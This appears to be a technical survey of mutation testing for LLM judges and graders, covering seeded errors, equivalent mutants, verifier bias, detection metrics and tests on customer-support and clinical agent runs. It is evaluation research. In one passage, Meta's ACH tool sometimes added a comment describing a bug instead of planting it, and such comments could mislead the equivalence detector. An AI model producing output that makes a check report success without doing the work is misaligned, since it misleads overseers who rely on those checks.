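Delcourt and colleagues combine fixed rules with model-written errors, and their study shows how much a mutation score depends on the choice of operators. They used 45 diagram-description pairs from an expert-curated collection and added five simpler pairs of their own. They wrote 11 operators and applied each one once to every diagram, except in three cases where this was impossible, for example because a diagram had no attributes to remove. This produced 547 mutants.

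Five operators follow fixed rules that delete, reverse or add something. For the other six, a language model invents a new element, because a random addition would be too easy to spot. The judges were Gemma 4 (a small open model), GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex, each given two prompts, one more detailed than the other. The six combinations of judge and prompt produced 3,282 judgments.

The researchers hand-labelled 209 judgments to tune the program that matches reported problems with recorded defects. On these judgments, 86 per cent of the matches the program accepted were correct, and it found 95 per cent of the true matches.

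Overall, the judges detected 82.4 per cent of the mutants. The rates for individual operators ranged from 62.3 to 97.8 per cent:

| Operator | Written by | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an attribute (a property, such as a book's title) | Rule | 62.3% |
| Remove a class | Rule | 72.6% |
| Remove a relationship | Rule | 72.8% |
| Reverse a relationship | Rule | 76.3% |
| Add a plausible class that the description doesn't justify | Model | 76.5% |
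| Add a plausible attribute that the description doesn't justify | Model | 77.2% |
| Add an irrelevant association | Rule | 77.5% |
| Add a class that belongs in the program code | Model | 86.6% |
| Add an attribute that belongs in the program code | Model | 92.6% |
| Add a class from another domain | Model | 95.8% |
| Add an attribute from another domain | Model | 97.8% |

The simplest operators produced the mutants that were hardest to detect. A missing attribute leaves nothing visibly wrong in the diagram, so a judge can notice it only by checking the description. Some of the low detection rate may also be due to deletions that did little harm, since the rule picked its target at random.

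The easy mutants inflate the total. The rates for the 11 operators average 80.7 per cent, slightly below the published total, although every operator produced about the same number of mutants. The average falls to 77.2 per cent without the two operators that bring in elements from another domain, and it is 69.2 per cent for the three operators that remove something. An evaluator could report anything from 62 to 98 per cent for the same judges by choosing different operators, so a total means little without the rate for each operator. Delcourt and colleagues suggest keeping the easy mutants in a separate category as a check of basic ability, or leaving them out of repeated tests to save money.

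To test whether mutation scores agree with manual assessment, the researchers compared them with annotators' final verdicts on the 428 problems that the same six configurations reported in ten unaltered diagrams. Precision, the share of reported problems that were real, was 64 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex, 36 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 32 per cent for Gemma 4. Across the six configurations, precision and mutation score had a correlation of 0.624 and ranked 11 of the 15 pairs the same way. Both were highest for GPT-5.3-Codex and higher with the more detailed prompt.

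This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it covers only six configurations. Two random rankings of six items would agree on at least 11 of the 15 pairs about 14 per cent of the time. The measures also capture different faults, since precision falls when a judge reports problems that don't exist and the mutation score falls when it misses real ones. GPT-5-mini detected 86.6 per cent of the mutants, almost as many as GPT-5.3-Codex (87.1 per cent), but nearly two-thirds of the problems it reported in unaltered diagrams were not real. A judge that lists many problems is also more likely to match the seeded one by chance.

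### Setting the subtlety

The quickest way to get mutants that are hard to detect is to keep the ones a judge misses, but this biases the results against that judge. Suppose judges A and B each miss 30 of 100 mutants, and their misses are unrelated. If the evaluator keeps only the 30 that A missed, A's mutation score is zero and B's is about 70 per cent, although the two are equally good. OpenAI's one-in-three check carries the same risk, but it mattered less there because most of the planted bugs were for training.

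Li and colleagues built hard sets both with and without this kind of selection. Their full set of 2,092 pairs was too easy, with most of the seven judges scoring above 90 per cent on most measures. One harder set contained the 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong. Factual fabrications made up 62 per cent of this set, compared with 25 per cent of the full one, so the judges' weaknesses had changed the mix of errors.

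For the other, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro add a minor flaw to the good answer and one or two true statements to the bad one, without removing the bad answer's main error. This gave 139 pairs whose selection did not depend on the judges' mistakes, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was itself one of the judges.

On omissions, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 11 percentage points in the selected set but trailed it by 3 points in the independently built set. Each comparison rests on fewer than 40 pairs, so chance could explain the reversal as well as selection could. Still, an evaluator who had only the selected set might have chosen the wrong judge for work where omissions matter. Omissions were hard in both sets. Sonnet had the best overall score in the independently built set, at 76 per cent, but chose the better answer in only 37 per cent of the pairs with an omission.

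Having a model rate the subtlety of errors avoids having to select them by whether the judges miss them, but the ratings may not be informative. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write the errors and score each one from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that detecting it required expertise in the subject. If an error scored below 4, GPT-4o tried again, up to three times. Almost 80 per cent of the errors reached 4, but the ratings barely predicted which ones the judges would miss (rank correlation −0.115).

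It is more reliable to define subtlety by what a grader has to do to find the error. Some errors contradict a neighbouring sentence, while others require a calculation, outside knowledge or a comparison with the question. The evaluator can grade each mutant's subtlety on this basis before any of the tested judges sees it, then try the mutants on a few people or on several models outside the test. If all of them easily find a supposedly subtle error, the evaluator can regrade it. The easy mutants should stay in the set under their own grade, because a judge that misses them has a more basic problem.

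### Keeping the writer separate from the rubric and the judge

Whoever writes the errors should not see the rubric. A writer who has just read "Does the answer give the correct boiling point?" is likely to change the boiling point. The mutation score then measures only how well the judge applies its existing criteria, not whether it catches errors they don't cover. A writer who wants to beat the rubric will look for its gaps instead and make the score too low. In both cases the rubric influences the choice of errors, so two rubrics can't be compared fairly. The writer needs only the question, the base output and the operators. Yang and colleagues follow this principle when they choose operators from the task and the reference answer. Deliberately looking for gaps is a reasonable way to improve a rubric, but the resulting mutants should be kept separate from those used to measure it.

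The model that writes the errors should also differ from the judge. A model can deliberately plant only errors it recognises. If it treats a common myth as true, it won't plant that myth as an error or flag it when judging. A test that uses one model for both jobs therefore tends to leave out that model's misconceptions.

Li and colleagues looked for an unfair advantage of this kind and didn't find one. GPT-4o wrote the errors in their main set but came sixth of the seven judges. This is only partly reassuring, because GPT-4o was older than most of the others and might have ranked low on anyone's errors. The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a second set of errors for some of the same items. Scores on this set were up to 40 percentage points lower, even when the errors were rated equally subtle. The ranking of the judges changed much less, with a rank correlation of at least 0.84 on four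 of the five measures they could compare. An evaluator can therefore compare judges on errors from the same writer, but a score of 80 per cent on one model's errors may be worse than 60 per cent on another's. Using two writers costs little more and shows whether the ranking depends on which model wrote the errors.

### One base answer and five mutants

Suppose a driver asks whether an electric car with a 60 kWh battery, charged to 80 per cent, can travel 300 km without stopping. The car uses 18 kWh per 100 km in mild weather, and the forecast is for frost. This is the base output:

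> At 80 per cent, your battery holds 48 kWh. In mild weather the trip uses 54 kWh, so you will be 6 kWh short and the battery will run flat after about 267 km. One stop on the way to add at least 12 kWh will leave you with 10 per cent on arrival. Frost can raise consumption by a quarter, so you would need another 14 kWh if it is freezing.

Each mutant below makes one change to this answer. Subtlety runs from 1 (obvious) to 5 (very hard to notice).

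| Subtlety | Operator | Place and change | Severity | How a grader could find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add something from another domain | End: adds "Fill the petrol tank before you leave." | Minor | Electric cars have no petrol tank |
| 2 | Reverse a conclusion | Sentence 2: "6 kWh short" becomes "6 kWh to spare" | Serious | The same sentence says that the battery will run flat |
| 3 | Change a calculated figure | Sentence 2: 267 km becomes 287 km | Moderate | Divide 48 by 18 and multiply by 100 |
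| 4 | Leave a term out of a calculation | Sentence 3: 12 kWh becomes 6 kWh | Serious | Add the 10 per cent reserve to the shortfall |
| 5 | Omit a limiting condition | Sentence 4: deleted | Serious | Compare the answer with the forecast in the question |

The wrong number in the fourth mutant matches the shortfall in the sentence before it, so it looks like a result carried forward correctly. In the fifth, everything that remains is true for mild weather, but a driver who followed the advice in a frost would have 60 kWh for a trip that needs 67.5 kWh, and would stop about 33 km short.

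## Checking that a seeded change is really an error

Changing "about 267 km" to "about 287 km" in the answer about the electric car creates an error, but changing it to "about 270 km" doesn't, because the exact figure is 266.7 km and 270 is a fair rounding. The operator "change a calculated figure" could produce either edit. The 270 version is harmless, so it is an equivalent mutant. A judge is right to give it full marks, but the raw mutation score counts this as a miss.

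Equivalent mutants also occur in code. This function returns the larger of two whole numbers:

```
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b: return a
    return b
```

If a tester replaces `>` with `>=`, the program takes a different path only when `a` and `b` are equal. It then returns `a` instead of `b`, which is the same number, so no test can detect the mutant. But in the fare program, the similar change from `<` to `<=` made the program charge 12-year-olds the wrong fare. A tester can't tell from the operator alone whether a mutant contains an error.

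### Why no program can always tell

A short argument was enough to settle the case of `larger`, but no program can settle every case. Suppose someone had a checker that could take any two programs and correctly report whether they behave alike. Take any program P and put it inside this function:

```
def original():
    P()
    return 0
```

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a mutant is equivalent to the original program. Consider a program that runs another program, P, and then executes `return 0`. A mutant changes `return 0` to `return 1`. If P eventually stops, the two versions return different values. If P runs forever, neither version returns anything, so they are equivalent. The checker could therefore determine whether any program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the checker cannot exist. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

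*Cerebro* (2021), a study of how to select useful mutants, points out that a tester who fails to detect a mutant may never know whether it is equivalent or merely "stubborn", meaning detectable by a test that nobody has found. Researchers therefore rely on approximations. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a mutant as equivalent if it passes an automated consistency check and its outputs match the original's on 1,000 samples. This method can misclassify a mutant that differs from the original only on rare inputs.

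Estimates of the share of mutants that are equivalent vary widely. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 4 to 39 per cent. Wang and colleagues, who built SMART, call the share "typically negligible" and ignore it when they calculate mutation scores. But even a small share can matter, because equivalent mutants end up among those that a suite misses. If 10 of 200 mutants are equivalent and the suite detects the other 190, its raw score is 95 per cent although it has missed no errors.

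An evaluator can't assume that missed changes are harmless either. *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024) examined mutants that several projects' tests had missed. Extra checks in the existing tests would have detected 19 to 84 per cent of them, depending on the project.

### How well models find equivalents in code

Shu and colleagues tested 13 language models on pairs of original and mutated code, 3,302 in Java and 1,088 in C, from a benchmark that labels each pair as equivalent or not. They used half the pairs for training and half for testing. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of mutants a model classifies as equivalent that really are) with recall (the share of true equivalents that the model finds). They calculated F1 for each label and averaged the two scores.

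| Method | F1, Java | F1, C |
|---|---|---|
| Best specialised code model, trained on labelled pairs | 86.6% | 91.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, trained on labelled pairs | 82.3% | 88.8% |
| Best model with prompting alone | 60.5% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt and no examples | 53.6% | 19.4% |

A program that always gave the more common answer would score about 46 per cent in Java and 45 per cent in C, so GPT-4 barely beat this baseline in Java and fell below it in C. These figures are weak evidence about current models, because the prompted models all date from 2024 or earlier and had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. The trained models' scores may be too high, because the random split let them learn from other mutants of the same 37 programs.

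The mistakes are more instructive than the scores. One of the researchers classified 129 wrong verdicts by hand:

| What the model got wrong | Cases | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Language rules and side effects | 37 | For example, `--fdist` also subtracts 1 from the variable `fdist` |
| The range of values that a comparison covers | 33 | For example, `>=` becomes `==` |
| Conditions set by earlier lines | 32 | Earlier code limits the values that a variable can take |
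| Different calculations with the same result | 19 | Recognising this takes some algebra |
| Opposite comparisons | 4 | For example, `>=` becomes `<` |
| Mirrored comparisons | 4 | For example, `>=` becomes `<=` |

The change from `>=` to `==` occurred in a collision-avoidance program. The original condition was true whenever two aircraft were at least the minimum distance apart, but the mutant's was true only when they were exactly that distance apart. The model classified the two versions as equivalent, so an evaluator who trusted it would have discarded a serious error.

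*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper et al., 2025) reports better results from an industrial tool, ACH, which plants privacy bugs in code from apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram, then writes tests to catch them. To avoid wasting effort on changes that don't affect the code's behaviour, ACH gives Llama 3.1 70B both versions and prompts it to judge whether they always do the same thing. A negative answer must include an explanation of how their behaviour could differ.

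The researchers manually checked 381 mutants that had passed the existing tests and found that 137 (36 per cent) were equivalent. The answer was usually obvious, and the assessor had to think noticeably longer about only 10 mutants. With "unsure" counted as "equivalent", the model had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47, so it missed more than half of the equivalent mutants.

Many of these failures occurred because the model had only added a comment, which the computer ignores, instead of planting a bug. This happened in 93 of the 381 mutants. One comment described a failure to check for inactive users, but the working code was the same as before. Such comments could easily lead the detector to classify the bug as real. Foster and colleagues then added a program that strips out new comments and discards any mutant identical to the original. The combined system reached a precision of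 0.95 and a recall of 0.96. They attribute these scores to most mutants being either obviously different from the original or obviously equivalent to it, rather than to the model being highly capable.

ACH's users can tolerate low recall, because an undetected equivalent only wastes computing time. In a mutation score, however, equivalents that the detector overlooks count as misses and make the suite look worse than it is. If the detector wrongly discards real errors that the suite would have missed, the suite looks better than it is.

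### Why people disagree about prose

Two programs are equivalent if they behave identically on every input, so the question of whether they are equivalent always has a right answer, even when nobody can find it. Prose has no comparable definition of equivalence. If the answer about the car said "about 260 km" instead of 267, the figure would be wrong, but a driver who relied on it would just stop to charge a little early. One reviewer could reasonably call this an error and another could call it harmless.

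Farrow and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement in medicine. They showed 117 pairs of original and altered answers to a panel of 12 reviewers, made up of doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Two reviewers saw each pair with the altered passage highlighted and independently judged whether the change could affect the patient's diagnosis or management.

In one pair, the original answer suggested paracetamol or ibuprofen for a child's ear infection and the altered one suggested aspirin. Both reviewers said the change mattered, because aspirin can harm children. In another pair, the altered answer about hair transplants cited an invented study in support of a statistic that was already correct. Neither reviewer disputed that the study was invented. One, a physiotherapist, said the change didn't matter because the advice was the same. The other, a doctor, said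 it did because a patient might be more willing to consent to treatment that seemed to have evidence behind it.

The table compares the agreement rates with those expected if two people answered at random, saying yes as often as the panel did.

| Type of change | Pairs | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing facts and instructions | 81 | 84% | 77% |
| Invented evidence, overconfidence, extra diagnoses or needless urgency | 36 | 36% | 55% |
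| All | 117 | 69% | 68% |

Overall agreement was no better than chance, so a single reviewer's verdict on a single mutant is weak evidence. The results for individual error types are more useful. Reviewers confirmed the error in all 18 reviews of wrong dosages, all 18 of wrong thresholds (such as a blood pressure target), and all 18 of advice to wait when the patient needed care, but in only half of the reviews of invented evidence.

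An evaluator can reduce disagreement by asking reviewers two separate questions: whether the altered answer now says something false or leaves out something it needs, and whether a person who relied on it could be worse off. The reviewers of the hair-transplant answer would probably have agreed on the first question. If they disagree on the second, the evaluator can put the mutant in a "disputed" group and report the score with and without that group.

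### Four checks for prose

The easiest check to run on every mutant is an automated text comparison. The model that writes the error lists each passage it replaced and the new wording. A program makes the same replacements in the base output and confirms that the result matches the mutant exactly. It can also limit the length and position of the edit. When a mutant failed, Farrow and colleagues told the model what had gone wrong and gave it one more attempt. They discarded the mutant if it failed again.

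Comparing the mutant's text with the original catches mutants in which nothing has changed. A quarter of the ACH mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests were identical to the original code. The comparison also catches unrequested changes elsewhere. A model told to reduce the charging stop from 12 kWh to 6 might also add a sentence advising the driver to charge for longer, which would partly undo the error. But the comparison does not show whether the intended change is wrong.

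A model verifier is a language model that reads the question, the base output and the mutant to check that the seeded change is really an error. Yang and colleagues had their verifier check whether the intended defect was present and whether it made the answer worse for that task, and they kept only mutants that passed both tests. Farrow and colleagues also had two models separately decide, before any editing began, which types of error suited each answer, because a dosage error, for instance, makes sense only in an answer that discusses medication. They went ahead only when both models agreed.

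The verifier should explain its verdict and give the correct version, so that a person can check it quickly. For the charging stop, a good explanation would be that 6 kWh covers the shortfall but leaves no reserve on arrival. Hiding the writing model's description of the error at first is also sensible, because the misleading comments at Meta suggest that a verifier may believe it without checking the text.

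An expert then reviews a sample of the mutants that passed. The sample should include every operator and every model that wrote errors, because a random sample could miss a rare operator that often fails. For each combination of 13 error types and three writing models, Farrow and colleagues chose three examples that had passed the model verifier. The clinicians judged that the error could change diagnosis or management in only 80.3 per cent of their reviews, so the verifier had let through a fair number of doubtful cases, like the 10 borderline ones among the class diagrams.

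Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Cerebro* puts their error rate at about 20 per cent when they judge whether code mutants are equivalent. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (2024) studied a game in which players create mutants and try to detect one another's. Only about 35 per cent of the mutants that players accepted as equivalent really were. Reviewers can easily conclude that a change is harmless because they haven't thought of a case where it matters. A reviewer should therefore try to describe someone the change would mislead, and mark the mutant as equivalent only if they can't.

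Finally, the evaluator should check that the base output was right where the edit was made. If it was already wrong, the edit may replace one error with another or even correct it, and a judge that gives both versions the same mark, or prefers the mutant, may be right. Farrow and colleagues did not verify their original answers. When they ran an automated fact-checker on 380 pairs, it flagged at least one claim as unsupported in 55.3 per cent of the originals. They could not say how many of these were real errors, but the figure is high enough to justify checking. The evaluator needs to check only the passage to be altered and anything that depends on it, and can do this before making the edit.

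The evidence for this check must come from outside the base output, because a verifier that treats the base output as correct will mark any change to it as an error, even a correction. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, describes a similar flaw in the tests for an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly a racetrack-shaped circuit, and one mutant reduced their speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the circuit 24 per cent narrower. The test allowed a deviation of only 6 per cent, but it still passed because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed. When Canedo based the expected width on the published speed instead, the tests detected 8 more of the 46 mutants in that part of the program. For a prose answer, the outside evidence could be a fresh calculation from the figures in the question, a medical guideline or another reliable source.

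### When the verifier has the judge's blind spots

A model verifier can also bias the score if it resembles the judge under test. Suppose that 200 mutants all contain real errors and that the judge would detect 130 of them, so its true score is 65 per cent. The evaluator uses the same model as both judge and verifier. The verifier discards as harmless 40 of the 70 mutants whose errors the judge would miss, although the test was meant to reveal those misses. The judge is then tested on the remaining 160 mutants, detects 130 and scores 81 per cent.

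An expert should review a sample of the rejected mutants as well as the accepted ones, to check whether the verifier has rejected real errors. Farrow and colleagues' clinicians saw only mutants that had passed the model's check, so they could not tell whether it had rejected any real errors. The evaluator should also report how many mutants the verifier rejected for each operator, since an unusually high number may mean the verifier fails to recognize the errors that operator produces.

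Using a verifier from a different model family helps, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Giving the verifier more information than the judge also helps. The judge has to find an error in a long answer without being told there is one, whereas the verifier can compare the two versions and consult a reliable source. Comparison alone won't help if the verifier treats the false version as true, because it may then label the edit an improvement. If the verifier and the writing model differ on whether a change is an error, a person should decide.

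### Correcting the mutation score

Checking every mutant by hand is often impractical, but a sample is enough to estimate how equivalents affect the score. Suppose a judge detects 130 of 200 mutants, for a raw score of 65 per cent. An expert reviews a random sample of 40 of the 70 missed mutants and finds that 12 (30 per cent) are equivalent. About 21 of the 70 are therefore probably equivalent.

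corrected score = 130 ÷ (200 − 21) = 130 ÷ 179 ≈ 73 per cent

Subtracting only the 12 known equivalents would give 69 per cent, which is too low because it treats all 30 unreviewed misses as real errors.

Another sample of 40 might have contained 9 equivalents or 15. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion, runs from 18 to 45 per cent. This gives 13 to 32 equivalents among the misses and a corrected score of 69 to 77 per cent. The range is slightly too wide because the formula assumes that the sample came from a much larger group. Adjusting for the expert having already seen 40 of the 70 misses narrows it to about 70 to 76 per cent. Neither range accounts for mistakes by the expert.

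The correction is smaller when few of the misses are equivalent or the raw score is low. In one part of the air traffic simulator, Canedo's automatically generated tests detected only 20.45 per cent of the mutants. Canedo inspected 30 of the 165 mutants that both these tests and the hand-written ones had missed, and found that 6.7 per cent could not be detected by any test. The Wilson interval for that share was 1.8 to 21.3 per cent, and even the upper end would raise the score to only about 24 per cent.

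In software, the misses are the only mutants that need this review, because a test cannot detect a change that makes no difference. An LLM judge can. It might deduct marks for "about 270 km", for example, although the figure is a fair rounding. This is a false alarm, but the raw score counts it as a success. The evaluator should therefore also review a sample of the detected mutants and remove the equivalents from both parts of the fraction:

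corrected score = real errors detected ÷ all real errors

Suppose the expert reviews 40 of the 130 detected mutants and finds that 4 are equivalent:

| | Mutants | Reviewed | Equivalent in sample | Estimated equivalents | Estimated real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 130 | 40 | 4 | 13 | 117 |
| Missed | 70 | 40 | 12 | 21 | 49 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | 16 | 34 | 166 |

The corrected score is 117 ÷ 166, or about 70 per cent, instead of 73. The table also suggests that the judge penalised 13 of 34 harmless changes, which would itself be a serious fault.

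Equivalents matter less when comparing graders. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) makes this point about fuzzers, tools that test programs with large numbers of generated inputs. If every tool is tested on the same mutants, the equivalents are the same for all of them. The argument holds for LLM judges only if they are equally unlikely to penalise harmless changes. Suppose another judge also detects 130 of the 200 mutants, but all 130 contain real errors. Both judges have a raw score of 65 per cent, but the new judge has detected 78 per cent of the 166 real errors, compared with 70 per cent for the original judge.

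## Scoring detection against false alarms

Suppose a judge gives an answer 92 out of 100, then gives a copy with a seeded error 90. The drop may be due to the error or to random variation in the judge's scoring. The evaluator's rule determines whether it counts as a detection, and different rules can produce very different mutation scores from the same marks.

### What counts as a detection

The most lenient rule counts any fall in score as a detection. It suits unit tests but not most LLM judges, whose scores vary from one grading to the next. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had each grader score the same projects three times, and a grader's scores for the same project differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. A judge this variable could give an unaltered copy a lower score nearly half the time, and the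 rule would wrongly count each of those falls as a detection.

Requiring the score to fall by a minimum amount removes most of this noise. The evaluator can grade some unaltered answers twice and choose a threshold such that few scores fall that far the second time. But a threshold also hides small deductions that the judge made because of the error. If each rubric item is worth 4 points and the threshold is 5, a judge that deducts all 4 points from the relevant item is still counted as missing the error, which is why Yang and colleagues also set a threshold for single items.

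Many judges give a yes/no verdict instead of a mark, and the evaluator can count a mutant as detected if the judge flags it. But the judge may have flagged it for a reason unrelated to the planted error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether four judges detected that an answer cited an internet standard that had been replaced. Three of the judges found fault with 19 to 22 of the 48 correct answers, which cited the current standard, but none of the faults they reported concerned whether the standard was in force. An evaluator who counted any reported fault would record all of these as false alarms, and would count similar reports about a mutant as detections.

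The strictest rule requires a comment that names the seeded error, as in the study of class diagrams. Such a comment is the best evidence that the judge found the error, but a judge can also find it and describe it in unexpected terms. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges on the work of a simulated customer-support agent. One judge flagged all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the refund policy for an invented product, but classified 35 of them as using the wrong tool. That description is reasonable, though it differs from Mohammadi's label for the error.

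A judge can also name the error and pass the output anyway. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, reviewed 40 explanations from judges that had declared a faulty run safe. In nine of the explanations, the judge acknowledged that the agent had reported a value that contradicted the patient's record.

A judge that chooses between two answers detects an error when it prefers the base output to the mutant. The evaluator should present each pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer comes first. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) did this with a small open model and ten English reference answers. When the model chose a winner, it chose the better answer 81.5 per cent of the time, but its verdict was the same in both orders for only 63 per cent of pairs.

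Even when the evaluator uses the suite's own scoring rule, a separate record of whether the judge named the error is useful because it distinguishes errors the judge missed from those it found but didn't penalise.

### Four measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Mutants flagged ÷ all mutants |
| False-alarm rate | Base outputs flagged ÷ all base outputs |
| Paired discrimination | (Pairs with only the mutant flagged − pairs with only the base output flagged) ÷ all pairs |
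| Paired AUROC | (Pairs in which the mutant gets the worse score + half the ties) ÷ all pairs |

Sensitivity is the same as the mutation score once the evaluator has removed the equivalent mutants. The other measures show how much of it is real detection. Suppose a judge grades 100 mutants and their 100 base outputs:

| | Base output flagged | Base output not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutant flagged** | 45 | 35 | 80 |
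| **Mutant not flagged** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The judge's sensitivity is 80 per cent, but it also flags half of the base outputs. In 45 of the 100 pairs it flags both versions, so the seeded error made no difference to the verdict. It flags only the seeded version in 35 pairs and only the base version in 5, so paired discrimination is (35 − 5) ÷ 100, or 0.30. The subtraction also allows for noise, since random changes in the judge's verdict should occur about equally often in each direction.

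Paired discrimination is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses. In Mohammadi's tests, an 8-billion-parameter model flagged 397 of 400 runs, which gave it a sensitivity of 99 per cent but a paired discrimination of −0.01.

The standard AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen bad output gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. The paired version compares each mutant only with its own base output, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect it. Guessing would produce a value of 0.5.

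With yes/no verdicts, paired AUROC adds no information to paired discrimination, because it always equals (1 + paired discrimination) ÷ 2. In the example, it is (35 + 30) ÷ 100, or 0.65. It is more useful when the judge gives marks, because a judge that gives the original answer 92 and the mutant 85 has ranked the pair correctly even if both marks are above the pass mark. However, a judge that took one point off every mutant would have a perfect paired AUROC, while a suite that used its marks only to report passes and failures would still miss nearly every error.

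Many studies instead report the F1 score, but F1 depends on the proportion of mutants in the test set, so a judge that flags almost everything can score well. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), which used a set made up mostly of mutants, an LLM judge flagged 87.1 per cent of mutants and 53.3 per cent of correct models, while a set of automatic tests flagged 47.7 per cent of mutants and no correct models. The judge had the higher F1, 0.82 against 0.65. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from sensitivity reverses the order, giving 0.34 for the judge and 0.48 for the tests.

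### Control edits

Base outputs show how often a judge flags unedited work, but a mutant both contains an error and has been edited. If the model that writes the errors also writes clumsy sentences, a judge might penalise the clumsiness instead. A control edit tests for this with a harmless change, preferably made by the same model and of about the same length. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), for example, tests judges on rewrites that break the rubric and on paraphrases and layout changes that should not affect the verdict.

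*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on deciding whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5 per cent of harmless edits and 31.9 per cent of edits that exaggerated the claim. They were therefore responding to the exaggeration and not just to the editing, although they missed most exaggerated claims.

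Edits meant to be harmless need checking as carefully as errors do. Chen and colleagues had a model pad some sentences with phrases such as "as is often observed", which looked like filler but added a claim about the evidence. Most annotators thought that 67 per cent of the first 46 padded or elaborated sentences had changed in meaning. Rewording the instructions three times didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected a list of such phrases reduced the figure to 11 per cent. The annotators still could not agree on whether describing something more precisely changes a claim. Chen and colleagues excluded both padding and elaboration, and only 96 of the 190 intended controls remained.

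Some verdict changes after a control edit are also noise. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out, in the context of reworded instructions, that a judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. The evaluator should therefore regrade some unaltered outputs too. If the verdict changes on 4 per cent of unaltered outputs, 6 per cent of control edits and 40 per cent of mutants, editing itself adds only about 2 percentage points to the 4 per cent caused by noise.

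Shah and colleagues used a more demanding control, which they call a decoy. It is a correct answer that resembles the faulty ones because it cites an older standard that a newer one has updated but not replaced. In one test, the researchers also gave the judges a list of replacements with half the entries removed. GPT-5.5 caught only 9 of the 24 faults missing from the list and flagged none of the 48 decoys. When warned that the list was incomplete, it caught 23 of the 24 faults but also flagged 8 decoys. An evaluator who tested only the faulty answers would have missed this increase in false alarms.

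This trade-off makes it hard to compare judges at their default settings, because one may simply be stricter than another. Chen and colleagues asked every judge for a graded score, then set the cut-offs so that each judge kept its verdict on at least 90 per cent of the harmless edits. They compared sensitivity only after matching the judges this way.

### Errors that the grader cannot see

Mohammadi's simulated agent handles refund requests. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy, checks eligibility, issues a refund or passes the case to a person, and then replies to the customer. Mohammadi put one error into each of 300 copies of correct runs, 50 for each of six error types. Four of the types, such as skipping the eligibility check, left the reply unchanged.

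One judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, saw only the request and the reply. It flagged 34 to 76 per cent of faulty runs of each of these four types, but its paired discrimination was zero for all of them. Its verdicts depended on the kind of request. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of 50 correct runs in which the agent had to refuse a refund for one of three common reasons. Errors that can occur only in refunds therefore seemed easier to detect.

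No judge with the same information could have done better. If the edit leaves the judge's input unchanged, the judge has the same probability p of flagging the mutant and the base output, so its expected discrimination is p − p = 0. A better model or prompt can change p, but not the difference. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, sensitivity on the four types fell to between 20 and 26 per cent and discrimination stayed at zero. The argument does not apply to a judge that can look up the missing information.

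An evaluator should therefore label each mutant by whether its error appears in the grader's input, and score the two groups separately. If the grader misses errors that are absent from its input, the remedy is to give it more of the run. The same Qwen model flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones when it was given every step and told to check each one. The instructions mattered too, since its discrimination on these errors was 0.69 instead of 1 in a later experiment where it was given every step but told to judge only the reply.

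A judge can miss an error even when the error is in its input. Another of Mohammadi's error types was an invented promise added to the reply. The judge that checked every step caught all 8 promises of a voucher, but only 1 of 42 other promises, such as a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription.

### A test on clinical agents

Ghafouri used the same paired design for agents that work with patients' electronic records. The tasks came from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 physician-written tasks in which an agent looks up results and places orders on a simulated hospital server. Only three required a medication order, so Ghafouri added 15 on replacing magnesium or potassium. Two agents each attempted all 315 tasks twice, for a total of 1,260 runs.

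Every base run had to pass both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Ghafouri used 137 of the agents' runs and wrote scripts for another 56, mostly where no suitable run was available. From these 193 correct runs, Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies with one error each and 60 control copies with some fields reordered or a trailing zero added to a number. Six open-weight models judged all 669 runs under eight combinations of information and instructions.

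This table shows average results for judges instructed to check each step. Each row adds to the information in the row above.

| What the judge saw | Discrimination, final answer unchanged | Discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Server's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
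| Agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw the full record achieved a discrimination of 0.75 over all 416 faulty copies. Ghafouri also asked for an overall assessment instead of a check of each step. In that test, judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56 per cent of the correct runs and still could not tell them from the faulty ones. The control edits had little effect on the verdicts.

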